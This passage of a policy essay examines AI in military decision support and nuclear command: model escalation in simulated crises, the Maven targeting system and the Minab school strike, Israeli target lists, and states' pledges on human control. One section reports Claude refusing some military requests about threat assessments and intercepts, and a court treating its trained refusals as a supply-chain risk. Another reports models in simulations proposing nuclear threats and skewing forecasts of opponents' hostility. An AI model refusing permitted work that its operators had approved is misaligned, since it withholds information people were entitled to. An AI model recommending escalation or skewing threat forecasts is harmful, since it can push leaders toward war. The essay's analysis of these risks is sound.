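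The staff can then reject the answer or ask again. Because models often give different answers to the same question, asking again may produce the option somebody wanted. If a model proposes a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five runs will propose it. An officer who favours a threat can keep asking until he gets one and then tell his superiors that the software recommended it. The recommendation then reflects his preference at least as much as the model's tendencies.

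The leader also has his own view. In the aircraft experiments, when an adviser disagreed with people, they kept their first answer slightly more than half the time. Advice to make a nuclear threat would change nothing if the leader had already decided to make one or had ruled it out. It would matter most to a leader who was undecided or new to the job, or who wanted support for a decision his ministers opposed.

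Those ministers provide rival advice, and a second model could too. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their recommendations, so a staff that consulted two models would often have to resolve a disagreement. The disagreement would be useful if it made people go back to the evidence. But if the foreign minister and the general had used the same model to prepare, the leader might mistake their agreement for two independent opinions.

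A model that escalates as a player may not cause a leader who consults it to escalate, and one that holds back as a player may still be unsafe as an adviser. A model can make a leader escalate without recommending force, by describing the opponent as more hostile than he is. Payne's data on forecasts may therefore be more relevant to decision support than the number of nuclear strikes. On his scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, Gemini overestimated the severity of its opponents' next actions by an average of 55 points, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43. A staff that used Gemini's forecasts might prepare for attacks that weren't coming, and one that used GPT-5.2's might be caught by surprise. The models' tendency to treat accidents as deliberate would also be dangerous in an intelligence summary, because it would exaggerate the opponent's hostility.

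The next step would be to add people to the simulations. Elbaum and Panter suggest having them make the decisions at critical moments, and Jensen and colleagues want to know whether the tendencies they found alter decisions in more realistic settings. An experiment could have former officials play the same crisis with no model, with a model that forecasts too much aggression, or with one that forecasts too little. If the three groups made nuclear threats equally often, the models' tendencies would matter much less than the headlines suggested.

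## What military AI in use has changed

The American Maven Smart System is the best-documented AI decision-support system used in a major war. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

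As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains, Maven shows satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. A target moves through the program in roughly these steps:

1. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around a possible target.
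2. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
3. Staff fix the location, remove targets that would be unlawful to strike and rank the rest.
4. An algorithm proposes aircraft or launchers for the strike, and the user compares them by time, distance and fuel.
5. The request goes to an officer who has the authority to approve it.
6. A unit fires, and analysts assess the damage in the same program.

Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, estimates that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If he is roughly right, much of the time Maven saves was spent on clerical work.

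Maven also includes a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which users can question in ordinary English. Accounts differ on what else it does. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A New York Times report, which the Oman Observer ran as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, states that Claude doesn't directly create targets. Both could be true, since Claude could rank targets without adding any to the list. But when staff have time to examine only the top of the list, the ranking determines which of the listed targets they examine.

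Military AI has not formally changed who can approve a strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes software that sends each request up the chain of command under existing army doctrine. Nobody has published records of which ranks approved strikes before and after Maven arrived, so there is no direct evidence that it moved decisions up or down.

Many more people now use Maven. CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Instructors are preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Eight hours is probably enough to learn the controls, but it seems short for learning when to distrust the display, a skill the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked.

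### Targets per hour

Probasco also reports the best-known figure about staff. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, about 20 soldiers of the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. She doesn't publish the measure of performance, and the soldiers were working through simulations or firing at practice targets. The comparison also leaves out employees of the companies, at least 21 in all, that helped develop the system.

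Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, makes a much larger claim. In an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he recalled that planning strikes on about 1,000 targets in Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, his figures mean that labour per target fell by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600. That is believable only if the one person assembled the list from records that others had compiled over many years, in which case the list's accuracy depended on those records.

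According to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, a senior targeting officer gave a more modest estimate that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

| Rate | Kind of figure | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour without Maven | One officer's estimate | 2 minutes |
| 80 an hour with Maven | The same officer's estimate | 45 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | A goal of army leaders | 3.6 seconds |
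| 1,000 in the first 24 hours in Iran | Reported number of targets struck | 86 seconds |

These averages don't show how long people spend reviewing each target, because many people work on different targets at once and planners prepare much of the target list before a war. If twenty people split 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds. An officer could reject a duplicate in that time but could hardly find out whether a building's use had changed.

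The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they had struck 13,000 targets after a month. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But that total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available, and nobody has published a comparison that separates their effect from Maven's. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war.

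Political leaders set the pace of targeting. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, cites officials who took part in a Pentagon inquiry and said the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault. This left little time to finalise targets, and staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the list-making that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The time saved went into more strikes rather than longer review. By July, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

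Having less time for review matters because the software has been less accurate than people. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Developers have probably improved it since.

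*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that harm to civilians increased in Somalia, where American forces experimented with Maven early on, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, which could explain the increase. The finding still counts against the claim that AI had already made American targeting more precise.

### The school in Minab

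On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

American databases still listed the school as a military site because it stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed a fence between the school and the compound by 2016, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

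Several safeguards could still have prevented the strike on the school. CNN reported in July that warnings in the Pentagon's targeting systems marked the records of some Iranian sites as outdated, and that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those sites anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the reason was "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first and left those of fixed sites largely unverified.

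Officers are also expected to check old records against newer imagery. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times found that they had relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. That finding is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018, and no public account explains the discrepancy.

Another check had disappeared for reasons unrelated to AI. In recent years, specialists in preventing civilian harm had routinely reviewed targets like this one. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Centcom's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and no specialist reviewed the site. Nobody knows whether one would have noticed the school.

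How much AI contributed is disputed. The officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with its wrong classification, and that it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, former officials had already argued in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people had supplied the outdated data.

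These accounts are compatible. People entered the record, failed to correct it and approved the strike. The software seems to have changed their belief about who was checking. If staff thought Maven would flag a bad record, they would take the absence of a flag as a sign that the record was good, a form of automation bias that the aircraft experiments didn't test. But according to CNN, commanders had alerts and went ahead, so a better alert might not have been enough.

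Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies.

Most of what is known about the decision comes from anonymous officials. Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold back the Pentagon's report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and the Pentagon had not published it by 26 November. Outsiders therefore don't know which officer approved the strike, how long that officer had to decide, or whether Maven's ranking put the school on the first day's target list.

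### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel was using AI to produce targets on a large scale before Maven was used in the war in Iran. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that his forces used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 fighting a machine produced 100 in one day. The journalist Yuval Abraham has reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that a system called the Gospel recommends buildings to strike, and that another, Lavender, marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

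Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war that began in October 2023. They said the army checked a sample of several hundred, found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, and allowed staff to adopt its lists. According to them, an officer then spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the names were wrong.

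The officers also said that the length of the list depended on the minimum score for counting someone as a militant. When commanders wanted more targets, staff could lower that minimum. Setting this technical threshold was in effect a decision about whom to attack, as in the hypothetical example of the flagged launchers.

The Israeli army denies much of this. It says it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently. Neither the army nor the officers have released records that would settle this. A database that scores people could fit both descriptions, so the real disagreement is over how carefully analysts examined the people it listed.

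Gaza also provides some evidence about the rank at which decisions are made. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 gave mid-ranking officers the authority to attack thousands of targets that had never been a priority, including ordinary fighters, and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Commanders chose to move this authority down the ranks, but the software probably made their order easier to carry out, since it supplied far more targets than a few senior officers could have examined themselves.

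### Ukraine, Russia and China

In Ukraine, software has let small units do work that once needed a headquarters. GIS Arta, a program that assigns a target to a suitable gun nearby, cut the time from sighting to firing from 20 minutes to about one in 2022, according to people involved with it. The program resembles taxi-dispatch software more than machine learning. Frontline units also share Delta, a digital map of the battlefield.

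Many Ukrainian drones now steer themselves over the last stretch of flight, after jamming has cut the pilot's link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The pilot still chooses the target but has to commit earlier and may be unable to call the drone off if a civilian walks into view. Software that finds targets by itself does less well. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

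The Ukrainian government also influences what these units attack, although drone pilots still choose their targets. The units earn points for verified strikes and exchange them for new drones, and the government sets how many points each kind of target earns.

Much less is known about Russia. Its drone crews use Glaz and Groza, linked programs that volunteers wrote, to send targets directly to artillery crews. This suggests that decisions are moving towards small units in Russia too, although its army is better known for rigid command. Ukraine's military intelligence service claimed in 2025 that the Russian V2U attack drone can find and select targets on its own. The service can examine wreckage, but it can't tell from a drone's parts how much choice Russian crews leave to the software.

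China last fought a major war in 1979, so the evidence about its forces comes from doctrine, purchases and laboratory work. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes at them.

China's leaders have a motive to use AI for central control, because they distrust many of their officers. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, has collected official Chinese complaints about the "five incapables", meaning officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Software could give such officers a ready-made plan, or let a superior see enough to overrule them. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had let an AI play the supreme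 commander in simulated wars, though only in the laboratory. These sources don't show that a Chinese headquarters has used AI to take decisions away from its units. But because the Communist Party insists on controlling the army, China seems more likely to use AI to centralize command than to delegate it.

### Suppliers in the chain

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified American networks. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful use" instead, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

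The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the two court cases that followed. In August, a federal court in California set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, because the statute concerned sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader law. The majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks amounted to manipulating the product, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary.

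Some evidence suggests that Claude's restrictions had already affected military work. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. An officer may know less when making a decision if the software won't summarise an intercept. Anthropic then developed a version for national security work but kept its two restrictions. No public record describes Anthropic or Claude stopping a strike, and American forces reportedly continued to use Claude through Maven during the war.

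Anthropic also had influence because it was hard to replace. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't simply switch to other models. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, so the Pentagon will depend less on any one company's terms. It will also face a problem seen in the simulations, that two models can give a staff different advice about the same crisis.

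Palantir may have more influence over targeting, though it has had no such public quarrel. Its employees at Centcom's headquarters keep Maven running, and its engineers built the function that now flags reasons to disqualify a target. If that function misses one, officers may again assume that the software has checked.

The clearest case of a supplier making a decision about escalation involves no AI. In 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend the coverage of Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk refused because, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, he feared that an attack on Crimea would lead to a nuclear response. Governments normally judge such risks themselves, but here a businessman did, and Kyiv could not overrule him. A company that runs a decision-support system could be in the same position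 during a nuclear crisis.

### From targeting to a nuclear crisis

Good results on 13,000 conventional targets would be very weak evidence of how well the same software could advise a president on nuclear use. In a conventional war, staffs choose thousands of targets and often see the result within hours, and officers far below the head of government make most of the choices. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, the decision to use one belongs to a national leader, and a mistake might leave no chance to learn from it.

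Feedback is often poor even in conventional targeting. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. An army that counts strikes without investigating them may never find out how often its software is wrong, even if it learns that the software is fast.

The more direct danger is that a war between nuclear-armed states would include conventional targeting of this kind. The record for Minab was wrong about a school. A similar record could still list a missile base as conventional after it had received nuclear warheads, and analysts who update mobile launchers first would be late to correct it. In an example with invented numbers, if 5 of the 1,000 targets on the first day had a nuclear role and reviewers had a 90 per cent chance of noticing each one, the chance that they would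 miss at least one would be 41 per cent.

Fast targeting could also lead an opponent to make its own decisions faster. In the war with Iran, the attackers killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within the first 24 hours. Leaders of nuclear-armed states who fear a similar attack have a stronger reason to delegate launch authority in advance, whether or not Maven helped find Khamenei. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war can't show how a nuclear-armed state would have reacted.

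India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. An Indian general, Rajiv Kumar Sahni, said afterwards that his forces had used AI to identify Pakistani equipment from its electronic emissions, with 94 per cent accuracy. The Indian government credited Akashteer, an automated air defence network, with intercepting every incoming projectile. Both claims come from India, and neither has been independently verified. India also says Akashteer gives frontline units the authority to engage hostile aircraft, which would move decisions down the ranks, though only for defensive fire.

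On 10 May, India struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The base was a plausible conventional target, because Pakistan keeps transport and refuelling aircraft there. But a former American official told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear is the destruction of its nuclear command, and that Pakistan could have taken the strike as a warning that India was able to destroy it. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear arsenal the same day, and the defence minister then denied that one was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire within hours.

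There is no public evidence that AI put Nur Khan on India's target list. Planners can choose an entangled target without software, and this time the fighting stopped soon afterwards. In July 2025, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that Pakistani officers had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile heading for the base carried a nuclear warhead. He had reasons to exaggerate the danger, but the figure isn't absurd given the short distances. India fired a limited number of missiles over the four days. If it had struck at the pace of the American campaign in Iran, Pakistani officers might have had to make that judgement hundreds of times a day.

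## What nuclear-armed states say, buy and promise

Governments keep their nuclear war plans secret, but they publish promises about AI and nuclear weapons. Diplomats negotiate these promises word by word, so the decisions missing from them deserve attention.

### Promises about human control

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in 2022, at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. They repeated the pledge in October 2025 in a joint statement to a UN committee, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), so the American commitment has survived a change of president.

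The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the launch order to the early-warning teams, and probably to the planners who write the president's options. Other wording weakens the pledge, because the three governments have not published a list of "critical" actions, and an analyst who looks at a software label for two seconds and confirms it is still "involved". Britain's defence AI strategy, also from 2022, promises human political control of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI in its strategic systems, which leaves room for AI at every level below the prime minister.

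In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to something narrower than the 2022 pledge. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Suppose software identified an apparent missile attack, wrote three options and discarded the rest, and a leader chose one of the three within four minutes. That would be consistent with the Lima statement, because a human made the decision, but much harder to square with the 2022 pledge, because software did most of the work of informing that decision.

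The Lima statement was still an achievement, since China had long resisted nuclear talks with the United States. The two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. That part of the statement covers conventional forces, but it doesn't require either side to do anything.

American law concentrates on what happens after the president decides. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm a message comes from the command authorities and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. The act sets no penalty for breaching this policy. A bill introduced in 2023 would have denied funding to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

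The same reluctance shows in a US-led declaration on military AI. The February 2023 draft included the 2022 language on nuclear weapons, but the version other governments joined that November left it out.

### Countries that have promised less

India's position on human control covers only the launch order. Its delegate told the UN committee that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. He added that AI might improve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and that governments should not stigmatise the technology as a whole.

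Russia objects to making such commitments now. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate argued that countries have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any pledge would be speculative and open to different interpretations. He also wanted nuclear-armed states to lead the discussion and to treat AI as one part of strategic stability. The vague wording of the 2022 pledge supports his point about definitions, but a government that wanted to keep its options open could use the same argument to put off a pledge for decades.

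Pakistan has asked for limits on military AI in general. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI shortens the time for decisions and diplomacy, and he called for a ban on military uses without meaningful human control. Such a ban would address conventional escalation more directly than anything the larger powers have promised. Pakistan would also gain if India had to slow down, because Pakistan has the weaker conventional forces.

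Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily promise anything about how it would control them. Under a law of September 2022, North Korea would launch a nuclear strike automatically and immediately if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. The law also gives Kim Jong Un sole command, so "automatically" may mean that officers would carry out a plan he had approved, with no computer involved. Either way, North Korea is warning opponents that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

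### The vote on resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. Mexico led the drafting, and the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as co-sponsors of the draft.

In the final text, the General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that put this into practice, and to report on them voluntarily where national security allows. The preamble describes how AI could distort the conditions in which leaders make decisions and leave them less time to decide. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind governments. Mexico assured delegates that the text created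 no new process and would cost the UN nothing.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. China, India and Pakistan therefore abstained.

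France, speaking for the three Western nuclear powers, objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The objection is accurate, since the text mentions benefits only for disarmament and for reducing risk in support of it. But it hardly explains why three governments that had already promised human control voted against it. The text's request to publish doctrines and report on them may have troubled them more, though their joint statement doesn't mention it.

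Some supporters also criticised the text. Switzerland voted in favour but told the committee that it mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI and did not address what human control of nuclear weapons specifically requires. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to win over nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back".

The Assembly also passed a broader resolution on military AI that day, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States were the only nuclear-armed states to vote against it. The American delegation feared it was a first step towards "a global governance regime", according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. These five seem more willing to discuss AI in conventional forces than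 in nuclear command, which is useful because their nuclear promises don't cover conventional forces.

| Commitment or demand | Launch order | Warning assessment | Options offered | Conventional strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | Probably, if "critical" | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | No | General call for prudence |
| US defence act for 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
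| India, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Yes, if part of nuclear command systems | Yes, if part of nuclear command systems | No |

The officer who approves the strike in the Iskander example would break none of these commitments, regardless of which software put the battery on his list. The 2022 pledge might apply if the same software later supplied the president's information about the crisis, because the word "informing" could cover that use. None of the three governments has said whether it reads the pledge that way.

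Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. He directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for such limits, and wants the major nuclear powers to commit formally to "effective" human control. That would be an improvement only if they also agreed on what makes control effective, such as how much time a person must have to check a warning and what other information that person must be able to see.

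### What the summits produced

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration. *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), from the Greek news site Newsbomb, prints the text and notes that it does not mention AI. The declaration covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

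They set no date for that dialogue. Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed in conversation that AI guardrails were good, but the reports don't say whether they had discussed weapons.

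The two countries' separate talks on AI have produced little on this subject. Officials held the first formal round in Geneva in May 2024, and Asia Financial reported that the talks were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. The Lima statement followed six months later. In September 2026, Axios and Reuters reported that Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents and a new dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help in a crisis if it also covered military software, but the announcement did not commit either government to rules for warning systems or targeting.

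Wider forums are not filling the gap. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the five-yearly conference on the NPT ended without consensus in May 2026. In November, another UN committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with North Korea among its co-authors. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the text explicitly excludes military uses.

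### What armed forces are buying

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than other uses, though some nuclear work continues, such as using AI in the cybersecurity of command systems. One reason for the low priority, a former US official told ChinaTalk, is that people who work on nuclear weapons already have to deal with late and expensive modernisation programmes, the size of the arsenal and worried allies, and many of them ask why they should take on AI as well.

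Kimball, by contrast, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are "racing" to put AI into both their conventional systems and their nuclear command. This is partly compatible with Scharre and Depp's account, since a department can give nuclear AI low priority and still work on it. But Kimball's article names no nuclear programme, while Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities. Their account is therefore the better guide to American spending, though it doesn't establish what Russia and China are doing.

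US Strategic Command wants to use AI for analysis. In a speech in October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. He also called for research into the indirect integration of AI into nuclear decisions, the problem Shanahan raised about language models. Cotton added that superiority in AI would help the United States integrate its conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. Closer integration may strengthen deterrence, but it also gives software used by conventional forces more ways to affect nuclear decisions.

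The best public evidence on AI in warning comes from experiments at NORAD. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, helped NORAD build Pathfinder, which combines data from radars and other sensors to track aircraft and cruise missiles approaching North America. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, described related experiments in which software looked for changes in an opponent's routine, such as more cars in a car park or a submarine preparing to leave port. He said this could give leaders days of warning.

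A full car park, though, is much weaker evidence of an attack than the heat of a rocket engine. A leader would get more time but a less certain warning, and might use that time to disperse bombers in response to what is only a training exercise.

Even less is public about other countries. The head of Russia's missile forces has spoken of AI in systems that guard missile bases, a modest use from which we can infer nothing about launch decisions. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China's satellites could detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. This suggests that China may be acquiring the ability to launch on warning. Although such detection doesn't require AI, a country that can launch on warning has more reason to automate the assessment of an alarm.

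Some Americans want AI to help with the options as well. Advocates quoted by Lawfare argue that it could give a president a list of possible actions when he has only minutes to choose. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposes keeping people in launch decisions but using language models to study how a conflict might escalate. Both proposals are consistent with the promise that a human will decide, but they could still change what that person decides, as the menu effect in *The Nuclear Biscuit* suggests.

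Giving nuclear AI a low priority makes an automated launch system less likely in the near future, but it does not reduce the risk from conventional intelligence software whose output reaches the president.

### Looking for flaws before a crisis

In a fail-safe review, a government searches its own nuclear forces for flaws that could cause a mistaken or unauthorised launch. The United States carried out such a review in the early 1990s, and in 2021 Congress ordered another that included command and warning systems. If a review covered AI, the reviewers might, for instance, plant an error in a conventional target database and see whether it reached a briefing at Strategic Command and whether anyone there could tell where it came from.

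This is one of the few safeguards that would reveal a change in the people who shape a decision. The reviewers could find out who labelled the images, who set the alert threshold and who can update the model. They could also compare the ranks that approve strikes with those that did five years earlier, which would provide evidence that the public debate lacks.

A review takes experienced staff away from other jobs and creates a list of weaknesses that would be useful to spies. Its findings also go out of date quickly, because a supplier can update a language model several times a year. If reviews took place only once a decade, their findings would mostly describe software no longer in use.

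A rival government can't confirm what the reviewers found, but it may not need to. A government that wants to avoid launching by mistake benefits from a review even if no one else believes in it, so it has little reason to lie about having held one. Kimball proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials, which would tell outsiders more. But it would be hard to find auditors whom both sides would trust and give access to their most secret systems.

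Arms control has relied on things that inspectors can count. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. That treaty expired in February 2026 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). Software is much harder to inspect, because an operator can replace it an hour after the inspectors leave. A digital fingerprint could show that a program had not changed, but only on the computers that inspectors were allowed to check.

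### Second sources and second signatures

A second source protects against bad information only if it can be wrong independently of the first. Suppose two warning programs each raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of tests. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm in about one test in 10,000. If instead a tenth of each program's false alarms come from a flaw they share, perhaps because both learned from the same simulated attacks, this will happen in about one test in 900, roughly eleven times as often. Testing each program separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

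A government can keep its warning sources independent by maintaining a direct feed from each sensor, as Strategic Air Command did after the chip failure of 1980, and by having some analysts work without the software. This requires extra staff and slows the assessment. In Blair's launch schedule, a president who insists on radar confirmation has to wait until about minute 15. A rival can see large radars and track satellites, but it can't tell whether one program processes the data from both.

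Requiring several people to approve a nuclear launch addresses a different danger, that one leader misreads the situation and acts on the mistake. The usual objection is that an attack might kill someone whose approval is needed. Suppose there are three authorised officials and a 90 per cent chance of reaching each of them in time. The chance of being able to order a launch is 99.9 per cent if any one of them can order it, 97.2 per cent if any two must agree, and 72.9 per cent if all three must agree.

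With these invented numbers, requiring two of three officials to agree lowers the figure by less than 3 percentage points. The real reduction could be larger, because one missile on the capital might kill all three and officials who disagree may need more than the seven minutes Blair allows. The rule also doesn't protect against bad information if all three officials have read the same summary.

The same idea is easier to apply to conventional strikes, where a second officer could review the targets most likely to alarm a nuclear-armed opponent. That officer would have to work from different records and be free to say no without hurting his career. A rival could read a published law that required two signatures, but couldn't confirm that the government would obey it during a war.

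### More time to decide

Governments can give leaders more time to decide without changing any software. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. If an American president planned to wait until warheads had landed before deciding, a false alarm would become clear when nothing exploded. The president would also depend less on a program that cut three minutes from the time needed to assess a warning.

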